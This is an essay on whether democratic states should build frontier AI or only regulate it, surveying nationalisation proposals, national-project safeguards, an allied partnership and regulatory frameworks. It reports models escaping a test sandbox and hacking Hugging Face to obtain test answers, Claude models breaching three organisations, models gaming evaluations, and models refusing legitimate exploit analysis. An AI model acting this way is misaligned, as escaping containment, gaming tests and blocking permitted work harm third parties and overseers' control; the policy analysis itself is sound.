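# Should Democratic Governments Build Advanced AI or Only Regulate It?

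## What a state does when it builds, owns or regulates AI

Public development of AI means that a state trains advanced AI models itself, or owns and directs the organization that does. No democratic government has yet announced a frontier model of its own, meaning one of the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. Private companies build nearly all frontier models, and governments mostly influence them through laws, tests and contracts.

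Some writers think this will not or should not last. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee, predicted in 2024 that the US government would fold the leading laboratories into a national project, a single government-directed programme to develop the most advanced AI. Others defend the regulate-only state, which sets and enforces rules for private developers and neither builds nor owns frontier AI. Still others want public ownership of shares in AI companies, or public AI, meaning computing power, data or models that public bodies own and offer for public use. Money and national rivalry matter throughout the argument, but much of it is about whether a state that builds or owns frontier AI has more control over its security than a state that only regulates.

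### What there is to secure

A trained model is in practice a very large file containing billions of numbers, called weights. Training adjusts the weights until the model performs its tasks well, which for a frontier model takes many thousands of advanced chips. Anyone who gets a copy of the weights can use the model without repeating that training. They can also retrain the copy to remove its safeguards, because the refusals that a company trains into a model are stored in the same weights. Some developers publish their weights on purpose, as the Chinese company Z.ai did with its GLM-5.2 model in June 2026, and nobody can recall the copies afterwards.

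AI security covers theft of a model, misuse of it, and a model acting outside its permitted bounds. In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, Barnett and Scher (2025) treat how to protect model weights, and what governments could do to promote that protection, as open research questions. They list knowledge of how to train a model separately, since a rival who has it can make a model without stealing one. Both work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that expects advanced AI to end in catastrophe unless governments intervene.

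Misuse means that a person uses a working model to do harm. Chemistry is a common concern because many procedures have both legitimate and harmful uses. According to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026), the company Scale AI and a US government testing unit wrote 600 questions about such dual-use chemistry to measure "uplift", the help a model gives a user beyond what that person already knows. Scale tested about 30 frontier models, and the best answered about 67% of the questions correctly, though such a score does not show that a novice could make a weapon. The models usually answered even the questions they flagged as potentially dangerous.

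Two disclosures in July 2026 illustrate the remaining problem. OpenAI was testing its models' hacking skills in a sandbox, a computing environment closed off from the outside. BTPM's *Why did OpenAI's and Anthropic's AI models hack other companies?* (2026) reports that the models exploited a flaw the company did not know about, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, an online library of AI models, to get the answers to the test. Anthropic then reviewed 141,006 of its own test sessions and found that its Claude models had entered the systems of three organisations. Daily Sabah's *Anthropic says its AI models hacked 3 companies during tests* reports that a misunderstanding with an outside testing partner had left the models connected to the internet, although they had been told they were not. A careful inspector might have caught Anthropic's error before the tests began, but it is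 much less clear that one would have caught the flaw that OpenAI's models exploited.

### The range of state roles

A state is least involved when it only regulates AI. New York and California have both passed laws on frontier models, as the law firm Pillsbury (2026) notes. Companies still decide what to build, within limits that legislators set and officials enforce.

A state becomes more directly involved when it tests AI models. In the United States, this is done by a unit of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). The unit began as the AI Safety Institute, became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in 2025, and was renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) in 2026. In May 2026 it signed voluntary agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to examine models before release. By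 then it had completed more than 40 evaluations, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, and developers often provided versions with safeguards reduced or removed so that evaluators could see what the models could do without them. The unit also assesses foreign systems, including GLM-5.2, according to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*.

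A state that buys AI has a customer's influence over the developer, including the option to stop buying. In 2026, the US administration announced a six-month phase-out of Anthropic's tools from US agencies after the company refused the Pentagon's request to loosen its limits on autonomous weapons. A state can also use export restrictions to influence AI development without being a customer. Since 2022, the United States has limited China's access to the most advanced chips.

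A state can go further and compel production. The Defense Production Act, a US law of 1950, lets the president put government orders ahead of a firm's other customers. In *Can You Nationalize a Frontier AI Lab?*, the blogger jhallard notes that it was used for medical supplies during the COVID pandemic and more recently for strategic minerals. Governments have usually made such work profitable for firms, jhallard adds, instead of simply commanding it. The post also argues that AI laboratories increasingly resemble heavy industry, with their land, turbines and grid connections. The comparison fits computing centres but is weaker for research, because a priority order cannot speed up research as it can a shipment of masks.

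A state can own shares in AI and chip companies. The US government has taken a stake in the chipmaker Intel, and Kalash (2026) reports in *Is the Age of Purely Private-Sector AI Coming to an End?* that India may take a small stake in Sarvam AI, a company that has benefited from public computing power. A state can also own the computers used for AI. The European Union is raising capital for "AI factories", which are centres built around publicly owned supercomputers. Owning these computers lets a state decide who uses them, but gives it no control over models that companies train elsewhere.

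A state can go further and own a laboratory that a contractor runs, as the US Department of Energy does with Los Alamos National Laboratory, where scientists designed the first atomic bombs. Los Alamos is one of the country's federally funded research and development centres, whose agreements with their government sponsors restrict work for anyone else. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) proposes that several such centres assess frontier AI because they do not depend on the developers' money.

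A state is most involved in AI when it builds a model itself. In September 2025 two Swiss federal universities, ETH Zurich and EPFL, released Apertus, a language model they had trained on a national supercomputer. It is a true public model, but it is far less capable than the most advanced models.

This order reflects how involved the state is, which is a poor guide to its power. A government with a non-voting minority stake in a company may have less say over it than a government that licenses the company's exports.

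### Soft nationalisation

*Soft Nationalization* (Cheng, 2024), a study from the research group Convergence Analysis, contrasts total nationalisation, in which a government takes full ownership and control of an industry, with a gradual process in which it gains control through many separate measures and may never take ownership. The study sorts these measures into thirteen sets, each running from mild to severe. Oversight, for instance, starts with monitoring data, then moves to inspections and then to officials stationed permanently inside a laboratory. Financial control starts with a stake of perhaps 10 to 25%, moves to a "golden share", which carries a veto over major decisions, and ends with a full buyout.

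The study forecasts what the American government will do and does not recommend any of the measures. It argues that a sudden takeover is unlikely because private investors had put more than a trillion dollars into the industry, the leading laboratories were tightly bound into companies such as Google, and policymakers would fear losing the country's technical lead. If Washington could meet its security aims with a few lesser measures, it would have little reason to pay for a full takeover.

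Events in 2026 fit the forecast fairly well. On 2 June President Trump signed an executive order on AI and cybersecurity. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) stresses that nothing in the order authorises a mandatory licence for AI models. Yet the order also set up classified tests of hacking ability and a scheme under which developers give the government early access to models that meet the threshold, for up to 30 days before their release to selected partners. Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) describes the arrangement as voluntary in form, but with substantial machinery behind it. A company that depends partly on government goodwill may not be able to decline.

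Companies have also restricted access to AI on their own initiative. Anthropic judged its Mythos model too capable at finding software flaws for general release and gave it only to chosen partners. The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* argues that this decision conceded the main premise of state control, that some capabilities are too consequential for an ordinary product launch. That goes too far, because a company can accept that access needs limits and still dispute that the state should set them.

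"Soft nationalisation" has no settled meaning. *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence*, from the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank critical of the idea, uses the term for equity stakes and wealth-sharing partnerships. Cheng's definition is much broader and includes inspections and government contracts, which are routine in many industries that nobody would call nationalised. Even so, regulation and ownership do overlap. A regulator that can veto releases holds, for that one decision, a power that people normally associate with owners. In the discussion under *Soft Nationalization*, a co-author of the study made the related point that owning frontier AI is not the same as controlling it.

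### Four questions about control

If ownership does not settle who is in control, we can define control more exactly by asking four questions about any arrangement. Can the state find out what developers are building? Can it stop them? Can it direct what they build? Must it answer to anyone for how it uses those powers?

Outsiders know less about advanced AI models than they used to. Of the 95 notable models from 2025 in Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, developers released 80 without their training code, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer disclose the size of several of their largest systems. Government testers see more than the public does, but testing a nearly finished model reveals little about what happened during training. Owners can also be unaware of what their models do. Anthropic's earliest breach dated from April, but the company found the breaches only in July, when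 it looked for them. Gregory Allen, a former Pentagon AI official, said in *Anthropic, OpenAI cyber failures raise concerns over US national security* (Gallagher, Manson and Robertson) that nobody knows how widespread autonomous AI hacking is. If a state had owned Anthropic in May, it would have known no more than Anthropic did, unless it had also insisted on better monitoring.

Stopping an AI model can mean halting its training, blocking its release or withdrawing it from use. In June 2026 the US government made Anthropic suspend its Fable 5 model for about two weeks, which showed that the government could withdraw a model without owning it or its developer. Owning one laboratory does not give a state the power to stop that laboratory's competitors, and neither owners nor regulators can recall model weights that have already been published.

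Laws are good at forbidding things, but much less good at directing research, for example by making a company put its best researchers on a problem the public cares about. In one small example, Hugging Face's staff tried to use Anthropic's models to analyse the break-in at their company, but the models refused because their safeguards did not distinguish studying an exploit from launching one. The staff used a Chinese model from Z.ai instead, BTPM reports. A government that wanted American defenders to have a capable American model could ask for one, pay for one or try to require one. If it had its own laboratory, it could also order one built, provided the laboratory was good enough.

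### State control and democratic control

The fourth question distinguishes state control from democratic control. Control is democratic when the people with the power to know about, stop and direct AI development are answerable to voters, legislatures and courts. A government can gain a great deal of control over AI without any of it being democratic.

In the American testing scheme, for example, the June order has the director of the National Security Agency both set the classified standard for dangerous hacking ability and decide which models meet it. The Federation of American Scientists objects that no qualified outsider can catch a mistake, and that the order gives no criteria for who counts as a "trusted partner" with early access. The White House finalised the testing framework in August but had not published it by 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing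 AI models remains hidden* (2026). There is a sound reason to keep the test questions secret, because developers can tune a model to any test they have seen, but this hardly justifies hiding the rules for choosing partners.

Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models* reports that, as of May 2026, Congress had passed no law establishing the civilian testing unit, and the unit's new director had lost the job after four days amid White House concern about past ties to Anthropic. A federal judge, meanwhile, called the Pentagon's decision to label Anthropic a supply chain risk "Orwellian". Anthropic could take that dispute to court because it was a separate company with its own interests, whereas a laboratory inside the government would have had less freedom to sue it.

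Barnett and Scher make the same separation when they compare possible futures. They rate a US national project as low in risk of misuse, because one central body can impose safeguards and limit the spread of dangerous capabilities, but high in risk of a harmful and lasting political order, including authoritarian rule. They rate continued light regulation as high in risk of misuse and moderate in risk of such a political order. These ratings are judgements, not based on data, by two people who favour an international halt over either course. Still, they show why a single scale from "less control" to "more control" is misleading. Supporters of public ownership often see the difficulty themselves. In *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them*, Schneier asks for national laboratories "operated under democratic control", which a transfer of ownership does not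 ensure by itself.

### Who builds frontier AI in December 2026

Companies build almost all of the most advanced AI. Artificial Analysis' *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (2026) ranked models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google in the top three places on 18 November. In a late-November ranking based on users' blind votes, published in IT之家's *AI 大模型周榜* (2026), Google, Meta and Anthropic filled the first ten places, and the best Chinese entry, from the company Moonshot, came 22nd. Open-weight models were 12 points behind the leader on Artificial Analysis' index in October, up from 3, although the firm had just changed the tests that make up the index (Artificial Analysis, 2026). Stanford HAI counted 95 notable models in 2025, of which industry produced 87 and academia on its own produced one. Some AI companies receive government money, however. Chinese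 government funds put an estimated $184 billion into AI firms between 2000 and 2023, according to Stanford HAI.

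## The case for the state as developer

Companies now build almost all frontier AI. In its strongest form, the argument for having governments build it is that advanced AI may give whoever controls it power comparable to a state's. Supporters argue that the companies answer to shareholders and that an outside regulator sees only what it knows to ask for, so an elected government should run the development itself.

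### The premises

Supporters mostly have in mind artificial general intelligence (AGI), which would match people at nearly every intellectual task, and superintelligence, which would far surpass them. Aschenbrenner (2024) expects superintelligence to bring a decisive economic and military advantage. If a company held that advantage, its government might no longer be the strongest power in its own territory.

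Other supporters assume less. In May 2026 Taimur Baig, chief economist of the Singaporean bank DBS, and Anthony Annett, formerly of the International Monetary Fund, argued for nationalising parts of the AI industry. In *Who should own AI?*, Khanna (2026) presents their case in full but thinks the state would do better as a referee. According to Khanna, they fear that someone could use an advanced model to disrupt banks, power grids or water systems, or to design a lethal pathogen. They also worry that a few firms are building the systems that whole economies may soon run on, and that the firms' economic power will turn into political power.

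The premise about shareholders drew much of its early support from a dispute at OpenAI in November 2023, when the board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, who returned within days. *Charting a New Course* (Leader, 2023) took the episode as proof that conflicts of interest, power struggles and secrecy make private companies unfit to develop a technology as consequential as the atomic bomb. The episode is odd evidence about shareholders, because the board that dismissed Altman was a nonprofit's.

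Competition can prevent a company from being as careful as it wants to be. Hastings-Woodhouse (2025) notes in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* that Anthropic's safety policy let the company lower its own required safeguards if a less cautious developer was outpacing it.

Supporters of state development doubt that a regulator would learn enough to enforce rules well. An executive order that President Biden signed in 2023 required companies to tell the government about very large training runs and share the results of their safety tests. According to Hastings-Woodhouse, it never required them to run any particular test or to report that a model had developed any particular ability. Such abilities sometimes surprise even the developers. A model can also be dangerous before release, for instance if a thief copies it while only the company's staff are using it. Ackerman (2026),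 in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, complains that outsiders cannot tell whether the laboratories are building an extinction machine or committing fraud.

However, owners also depend on reports, as Anthropic's late discovery of break-ins by its own models showed. Public ownership would help somewhat by removing a company's commercial reasons for withholding information from the government, but someone inside would still have to notice a problem and report it.

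The conclusion also depends on two assumptions that are not among the premises. The government must have the money and staff to build at the frontier, and voters, legislatures and courts must be able to hold it to account for what it builds. Leader says mainly that they should hold it to account. Aschenbrenner argues that they could, because American checks and balances have survived more than 200 years and several technological revolutions, in a passage quoted by *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, a critical review of his essay.

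### Proposals for public development

Leader made one of the earliest detailed proposals for democratic governments to lead the development of AGI themselves. Many people in 2023 wanted an international inspectorate for AI companies, modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), but Leader thought that too modest. Under Leader's plan, a National AGI Development Agency in the United States would develop AGI, drawing on companies and universities, and would concentrate on public goods such as health care and environmental sustainability. An AGI Development Act would set the agency's ethical and safety rules. A coalition of democracies would share research and resources, help choose research priorities and mediate disputes. Leader suggests paying for the agency with a special tax on technology companies.

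The agency would borrow from three American programmes: the central command of the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs; the public enthusiasm of the Apollo moon landings; and the open network of institutions behind ARPANET, the forerunner of the internet. The first and third are hard to combine, because ARPANET worked by spreading knowledge among many institutions, and a frontier AI project that did the same would lose much of the secrecy that central command is supposed to protect. Leader asks for a balance between openness and security but does not say which should take priority when they conflict.

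Baig and Annett are less committed to a single form. In DBS's *Kopi Time E178*, a podcast episode about their article, they ask whether governments should nationalise AI or at least hold a substantial part of its equity. Their case rests on public safety, strategic importance, fairness and what they call a common imperative. On fairness, they argue that the public deserves a dividend because taxpayers funded decades of the underlying research and the public produced the data on which companies train their models. A state can collect that dividend, which may well be deserved, without deciding what a laboratory builds. Only their worries about safety and private power support public development itself.

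Spencer Ackerman, a journalist who covers national security, makes the case from the left. Ackerman (2026), *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations*, would give the companies' owners no compensation, arguing that they hold a weapon of mass destruction and that the question is one of sovereignty. Ackerman cites a draft federal bill that Anthropic supports. By Ackerman's account, regulators would block a model over the risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing more than $1 billion of damage. A threshold for blocking a release does not make smaller harms lawful, so Ackerman is wrong to describe this as permission to kill up to 50 people. But Ackerman fairly complains that a company is helping to write the threshold for its own regulation.

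Ackerman relies on the Defense Production Act for legal authority. Hastings-Woodhouse notes that the act, read literally, might let the president compel AI companies to accept contracts, and also take control of so many advanced chips that nobody outside a government project could train a frontier model. Whether this would work without the approval of Congress or the courts is disputed. In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Cambridge researcher Belfield (2024) doubts that the law does much more than give government orders priority. Belfield expects strong legal and political opposition to any seizure, and estimates that buying the companies at market prices would cost trillions of dollars.

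Schneier avoids the problem of price by proposing that the United States convert OpenAI and Anthropic into public laboratories only if they fail in the financial markets, when they would presumably be cheap. Because the plan would only salvage failed companies, it offers little to anyone who thinks that successful AI companies are the danger.

### Recommendations and forecasts

Leader, Baig and Annett, and Ackerman all recommend some form of public ownership. Others in the debate only predict it, and a few both predict and recommend it.

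Aschenbrenner's best-known claim, made in the chapter *IV. The Project*, is a forecast that "some form of government AGI project" will exist by 2027 or 2028, because no startup can handle superintelligence. The forecast places the last stage of the work in rooms built for handling state secrets. No such project existed in December 2026, but the deadline has not passed. The chapter also dismisses licences and safety standards as well-intentioned but beside the point. BlueDot Impact, which runs courses on AI safety, summarises the chapter as arguing that a government project is inevitable and necessary.

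The argument that the state must build advanced AI itself rests mainly on the threat of espionage. Axios' *Leopold Aschenbrenner's "Situational Awareness"* (2024) quotes a warning that American laboratories would leak the key breakthroughs to the Chinese Communist Party within 12 to 24 months. So Aschenbrenner, who professes to "almost never advocate for heavy government involvement in technology or industry", makes an exception for AGI on national security grounds. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) says that all the frontier laboratories have almost certainly been penetrated already. It also warns, after a year of work on the question, that setting up and securing a national project would not be easy.

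In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project for "racing to and acquiring" AGI. Alex Karp, chief executive of the software company Palantir, warned in early 2026 that if Silicon Valley took everyone's white-collar jobs and also refused to help the military, the government would nationalise its technology.

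Altman's position is less clear. While Anthropic and the Pentagon were in open dispute, Altman said he had long thought "it might be better if building AGI were a government project". He added that this did not seem very likely on the current trajectory, Futurism reports. Slashdot's *AI CEOs Worry the Government Will Nationalize AI* treats the remark as a sign of worry, and the journalist Casey Newton thought that Altman did not want nationalisation, at least not yet. The remark is striking from the head of a leading laboratory, but it is weak support for any particular plan because Altman neither asked for a government project nor described one.

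A forecast that governments will take over AI development is a good reason to work out in advance what a government project would need, even though it isn't an argument that they should take over. Hastings-Woodhouse approaches the subject this way.

### How a national project would work

Hastings-Woodhouse assumes that the United States government has put all AGI development into one project under its direct control, and asks how to make that arrangement less dangerous, without taking a position on whether the country should centralise development or is likely to. The report draws on interviews with experts in AI safety and governance. It proposes seven safeguards, covering reporting, pauses, a board, audits, intelligence on rivals, treaty verification and the use of AI to do research.

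The board would have the most power. Hastings-Woodhouse wants it to include civilian experts who understand catastrophic risks from AI. An act of Congress would give it authority to approve or forbid training larger models and using a new model for research within the project. The Manhattan Project is the example to avoid, since its four scientific advisers were not full members of the committee they advised and could not bind it. A better example is the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, which oversees American nuclear weapons sites. The president nominates its members, of whom there are up to five, and the Senate confirms them. No more than three may come from one party. However, that board can only make recommendations, and Hastings-Woodhouse wants the AI board's decisions to be final.

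A supermajority of the board would have to approve a new model before training began, after the main phase of training, before the project's own staff used it, and each time the technical team wanted to give it access to new systems or data. For each approval, the team would give the board a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the system is safe enough for a particular use. The team would also report at regular intervals, whenever it increased the effective computing power behind a model by a set factor, and whenever a model showed any ability on a list of dangerous abilities.

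Any member of the technical staff who suspected an imminent danger could halt a training run by going to one designated colleague. That colleague would have no contact with the model, so the model could not manipulate the person responsible for stopping it. The staff member might have to justify the halt in writing within the hour. If the concern was credible, it would reach the board and a senior official within several more hours, and the board would decide whether training resumed. The president could also order a halt, but only through the same colleague, because the data centre would have no outside connection and so could not be shut down remotely.

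Other safeguards separate people whose interests might conflict. One team would audit the project's safety work for weaknesses, and another would estimate the probability of catastrophe at each checkpoint. The office that tracked China's progress would not help build AGI, since builders could exaggerate the threat to justify going faster. Several Manhattan Project scientists later concluded that mistaken estimates of German and Soviet progress had made them less careful. Another group, perhaps at Sandia National Laboratories, would develop ways to check that countries were keeping an agreement to limit AI. The project would also cap how much AI could speed up its own research, so that human reviewers could keep up.

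Congress could achieve much of this without public ownership by requiring private companies to file the same reports, submit to the same audits and give whistleblowers the same protection. A public project would need whistleblower protection too. Hastings-Woodhouse expects the technical staff to know about a danger first, and wants them to have safe ways to disagree with their superiors.

A single project would have one set of limits, with no domestic competitor to undercut them. That is an advantage over today's companies, though a smaller one if the project's leaders believe China is close behind. Hastings-Woodhouse accepts that fear of being overtaken could tempt the leaders to tolerate some risk of catastrophe.

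These safety rules also conflict with the usual reason for a government project, which is speed. Nobody can yet write a full safety case for a model much more capable than existing ones, so Hastings-Woodhouse concludes that pauses are likely and that following the rules would delay AGI. The commission that advised Congress wanted a project in order to race. Support for a project built for speed should therefore not count as support for one that follows these rules. Hastings-Woodhouse sets aside the general problem of concentrated power, although the report's list of crises to plan for includes a coup by insiders.

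### An allied partnership

Belfield's alternative is a partnership between the US government, allied democracies and the leading Western companies. The allies would include members of the EU and NATO, and countries such as Japan, South Korea, Taiwan and Australia. Belfield ranks this partnership, private projects and national projects from 1 (best) to 3 (worst) on each of seven properties.

| Property | Private project | National project | US-led allied project |
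|---|---|---|---|
| Legitimate | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Secure against theft | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Safe | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Avoids a harmful race | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Peaceful | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Hard for its owner to misuse | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Feasible | 1 | 2 | 3 |

Belfield bases these ranks on argument, not measurement, and offers them as a contribution to an unsettled debate. A national project ranks best on preventing theft because a government can impose strict vetting and physical security. It ranks worst on peace and misuse because one government would hold all the power and other states would have reason to fear it.

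Belfield uses "legitimacy" to mean that people widely accept the process as fair and that it spreads the benefits broadly. A technology that could change every society arguably needs the consent of more than one electorate, and a partnership would at least involve several elected governments. A partnership would also be hard to hide, because a joint programme of this size would face public debate in each country that helped to pay for it. The US government, by contrast, concealed the Manhattan Project's funding from the vice president, the cabinet and Congress.

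One argument for a partnership with allies and companies is that it would seem less threatening to a rival such as China. A rival that cannot win the race can accept American dominance, negotiate, or try to coerce the United States with anything from sanctions and cyberattacks to military strikes. It is more likely to choose coercion if it fears that one leader might secretly decide to use advanced AI against it. In a partnership, that leader would first have to persuade the allies and companies to go along. The partners would also have to tell one another when a large training run was due, how long it would last and how much computing power it would use, and they could share some of this information with the rival to reassure it.

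The partnership would work somewhat like the F-35 fighter programme, in which allies joined at different levels and those that paid more got more access. Belfield acknowledges that the F-35 became notorious for delays and overspending. The partners would begin by ordering the next generation of AI chips in advance and training a single frontier model, with tests before, during and after training. If this went well, they would repeat it on a larger scale. Eventually chipmakers might sell their newest chips only to the partnership, and older ones would pass to licensed users. No company could then train a frontier model alone, although no law would forbid it.

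Allies have bargaining power because much of the supply chain is theirs. The Dutch company ASML and Taiwan's TSMC are essential to making advanced chips, and South Korean and Japanese firms matter as well. Belfield suggests that if Washington shut allies out, they could threaten to build their own project, although Asian allies who rely on American protection might not dare.

Belfield's proposal would share ownership much more widely than control, which is its weak point. He expects the US government to be the main decision-maker, with allies consulted and free to withdraw. But a Dutch or Japanese voter could not remove the American president, and the right to withdraw would be less useful to an ally that had already paid for computers located in the United States and guarded by Americans. The claim about peace is also open to doubt, because a rival might find an alliance of all its opponents,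 with exclusive access to the best chips, more frightening than a single laboratory. Belfield admits that such a rival could feel threatened, and that going from perhaps four frontier developers to one would concentrate power further.

### The nuclear analogy

All these proposals compare AI with nuclear technology. In *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, Gibbons (2026) notes that the US energy secretary called the AI race "Manhattan Project 2" in February 2025. Baig and Annett make the comparison most directly. They point out that governments everywhere keep nuclear technology under state control because it can power cities or destroy them, and they think AI may deserve the same treatment if it has a similar dual use.

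Khanna objects that uranium is a physical substance, so a government can fence a reactor, guard an enrichment plant and send inspectors to see whether anyone has diverted material to weapons. AI consists of code, trained models and know-how, which have already spread through universities, public repositories and freely downloadable Chinese models.

AI development is also harder to inspect than uranium enrichment. An inspector at a nuclear site can measure how far a plant has enriched its uranium, and bombs need more enrichment than reactors. Hastings-Woodhouse points out that an inspector at a data centre would find no physical trace to distinguish a forbidden computation from a permitted one.

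Belfield replies that governments should track chips rather than code. Training a frontier model takes a huge, expensive and visible installation, and few firms can supply the parts. Each of the dual-use (civilian and military) items that nuclear exporters jointly control has between 6 and 59 manufacturers worldwide, whereas many steps in making AI chips have only one to three. Governments could keep a register of advanced chips and check their locations, for instance by sending a chip a coded challenge and timing the reply, which would arrive late if someone had moved the chip to another continent. Khanna concedes that the nuclear analogy has some force for the most capable models, but sees none for the thousands of firms that build products on top of them.

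The reply is good for models that nobody has trained yet, but it does not help with models whose weights are already public. Belfield also accepts that the scheme would be much less useful if better methods let people train frontier models with far less computing power or on scattered machines. The reply gives only limited support to public development, because a state can register chips and restrict their export without owning a laboratory. Nuclear history has precedents for both state ownership and regulation. The US government owns its nuclear weapons but licenses commercial power stations through the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. That agency took over licensing from the Atomic Energy Commission, which had both promoted and regulated the industry.

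Gibbons uses the comparison with nuclear weapons differently, finding it helpful insofar as it shows the danger of leaving so much to one person. The American president alone can decide to launch nuclear weapons, and the heads of AI companies likewise make decisions on their own that could eventually harm millions of people. The harm from AI would come later and less directly, after a company had released a model and other people had misused it. Nuclear weapons have no equivalent of a public release. Some members of Congress want to limit the president's power to launch first, and most Americans are uncomfortable with the present rule. The danger of one person having so much power is an argument against Altman's control of OpenAI's models, and equally against a national project that answered only to the president. A board like the one Hastings-Woodhouse proposes would partly address this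 danger, if Congress gave the board real power.

Some critics of the Manhattan Project analogy still want a large public programme. In *Beyond a Manhattan Project for Artificial General Intelligence* (2025), Chessen, a former diplomat, and Martell, the Pentagon's first chief digital and AI officer, argue that the Manhattan Project had a single purpose. They expect AGI to be useful almost everywhere, so they think a country gains more by spreading it through the economy than by restricting it. They also think that attempts to contain the knowledge will probably fail, and that a secret military project would increase public suspicion and could provoke a militarised race with China. They prefer a programme like Apollo, which, like the Manhattan Project, cost about 0.4% of American economic output a year, equivalent to about $100 billion today. The money would go to safety research, energy, shared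 data, AI education and technical approaches that companies neglect, none of which would require the government to take over a frontier laboratory.

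## The case for a state that regulates and does not build

Many people who think frontier AI is dangerous still do not want governments to build it. They would leave development to companies and use the law to make them careful, but they disagree about how much regulation that requires. Some want an agency that can keep a model off the market. Others want a narrow state role and would rely mostly on private inspectors or ordinary competition.

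### Strong public rules

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, used to ask lawmakers only for transparency. In his June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he explains that in 2023 and 2024 nobody could tell what form the risks would take, so detailed rules would probably have created paperwork and missed the worst dangers. He now considers the risks clear enough for binding rules, modeled on those for aviation. An agency like the Federal Aviation Administration would ensure that frontier models were tested and could block or reverse the release of any that failed.

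Anthropic (2026) published a detailed framework alongside the essay. It would apply to developers that train models with more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research. These companies would have to test their models for four dangers: biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control, and automated research that could make the other three worse. They would publish the results when they released a markedly more capable model. Every six months they would publish a report on their overall risks, including those from models that only their own staff use.

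A state that tests a model learns what the model can do under test conditions. *AI's Measurement Trap* (Gasser et al., 2026) warns that companies and their models learn what evaluators look for and get better at the test without becoming safer. *The Law of Evaluation* (Ho, Martin and Tagal, 2026) argues for ongoing evaluation because short trials and fixed question sets reveal little about how a system performs in real use.

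Testing a model also does not, by itself, prevent its release. OpenAI's own plan would require an evaluation by CAISI, the federal testing unit now called CAISSI, before release. But the Institute for Security and Technology (2026) points out that the unit could not block a model, and that a developer could release one anyway if the unit missed its deadline. A unit with too few staff to finish on time would therefore not hold up a release.

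Outside audits are meant to correct for companies assessing their own work. Under Anthropic's framework, each developer would have six months after the law passes to bring in an evaluator with no financial interest in the company. The evaluator would read the unredacted risk report, examine the most capable models, question the company and publish a review. Since companies might look for a lenient evaluator, Anthropic suggests that agencies rate evaluators and assign the best ones at random.

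Even a good audit may come too late. Leicht argues in *send them in* that many of the gravest risks begin with decisions about how to set up a training run, long before there is a product to inspect. Leicht wants a few outsiders permanently inside each laboratory, reading logs and internal messages and talking to executives. Amodei (2026) proposes much the same in *We Must Pace the Frontier* and cites the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks. These outsiders could check whether a company was keeping a promise to slow down, which no test of a finished model would reveal. Anthropic committed to admitting them without waiting for a law, but a company can abandon a voluntary commitment more easily than it can ignore a legal requirement.

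Incident reports let the state learn what has already gone wrong. Anthropic proposes giving developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident after discovering it. The definition of such an incident may matter more than the deadline. Anthropic's covers stolen or maliciously altered weights, catastrophic harm, loss of control that causes death or injury, and a model deceiving its own developer in a way that materially raises the risk of catastrophe. None of these clearly describes the break-ins that OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed in July 2026, which injured nobody, so on a literal reading both companies might have been free not to report them. According to LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, European law has a similar weakness in that the duty to report depends on one definition, and OpenAI did not report a May 2026 incident involving the software library RubyGems,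 perhaps partly because the scope of the duty was unclear.

A licence requires developers to get official approval before they act. A register is milder and only requires them to tell the government what they have. *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance* (Hadfield, 2026) recommends registers for frontier models and for AI agents that act on their own. Anthropic suggests licensing evaluators rather than models, although compulsory testing combined with a power to block comes close to licensing the models too.

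That power is the strongest tool in the framework, and Anthropic offers several versions of it. An agency could act if a developer had not published its reports, if the evaluator was unqualified, had a conflict of interest or lacked enough time or access, or if the assessments found a significant risk of catastrophe despite the developer's safeguards. It could seek fines, a ban on deploying further models or, in extreme cases, restrictions on models already in use. One optional provision would require the agency to go to court for each remedy. Another would prevent it from acting on its own judgement of the risk, which would protect companies from a vindictive official but leave the agency unable to act if the developer and the evaluator had both overlooked a danger.

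By November, Amodei wanted rules that applied earlier in a model's life. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) sets out five principles for legislation. By the time it appeared, a White House accord had also called for embedded evaluators. Under the principles, as described in Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026), companies would assess the risks before they trained a model or used it internally. They might have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to develop its successor, and they would have to meet safety thresholds before going further. Amodei still rejects a complete pause, partly because he fears that authoritarian states would build advanced AI first. Greg Casar, a Democratic member of Congress, thinks slowing down is not enough and has proposed a permanent ban on superintelligence.

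Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees that the commercial race rewards recklessness but objects to entrusting the remedy to Amodei, whose company is winning it. The objection is fair, though it does not show that the rules are bad. Anthropic's thresholds exempt small developers, which suggests they are not meant to keep newcomers out. But a limit on the speed of research could still favor whichever developer was ahead when it took effect.

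### The Institute for Progress's 23 recommendations

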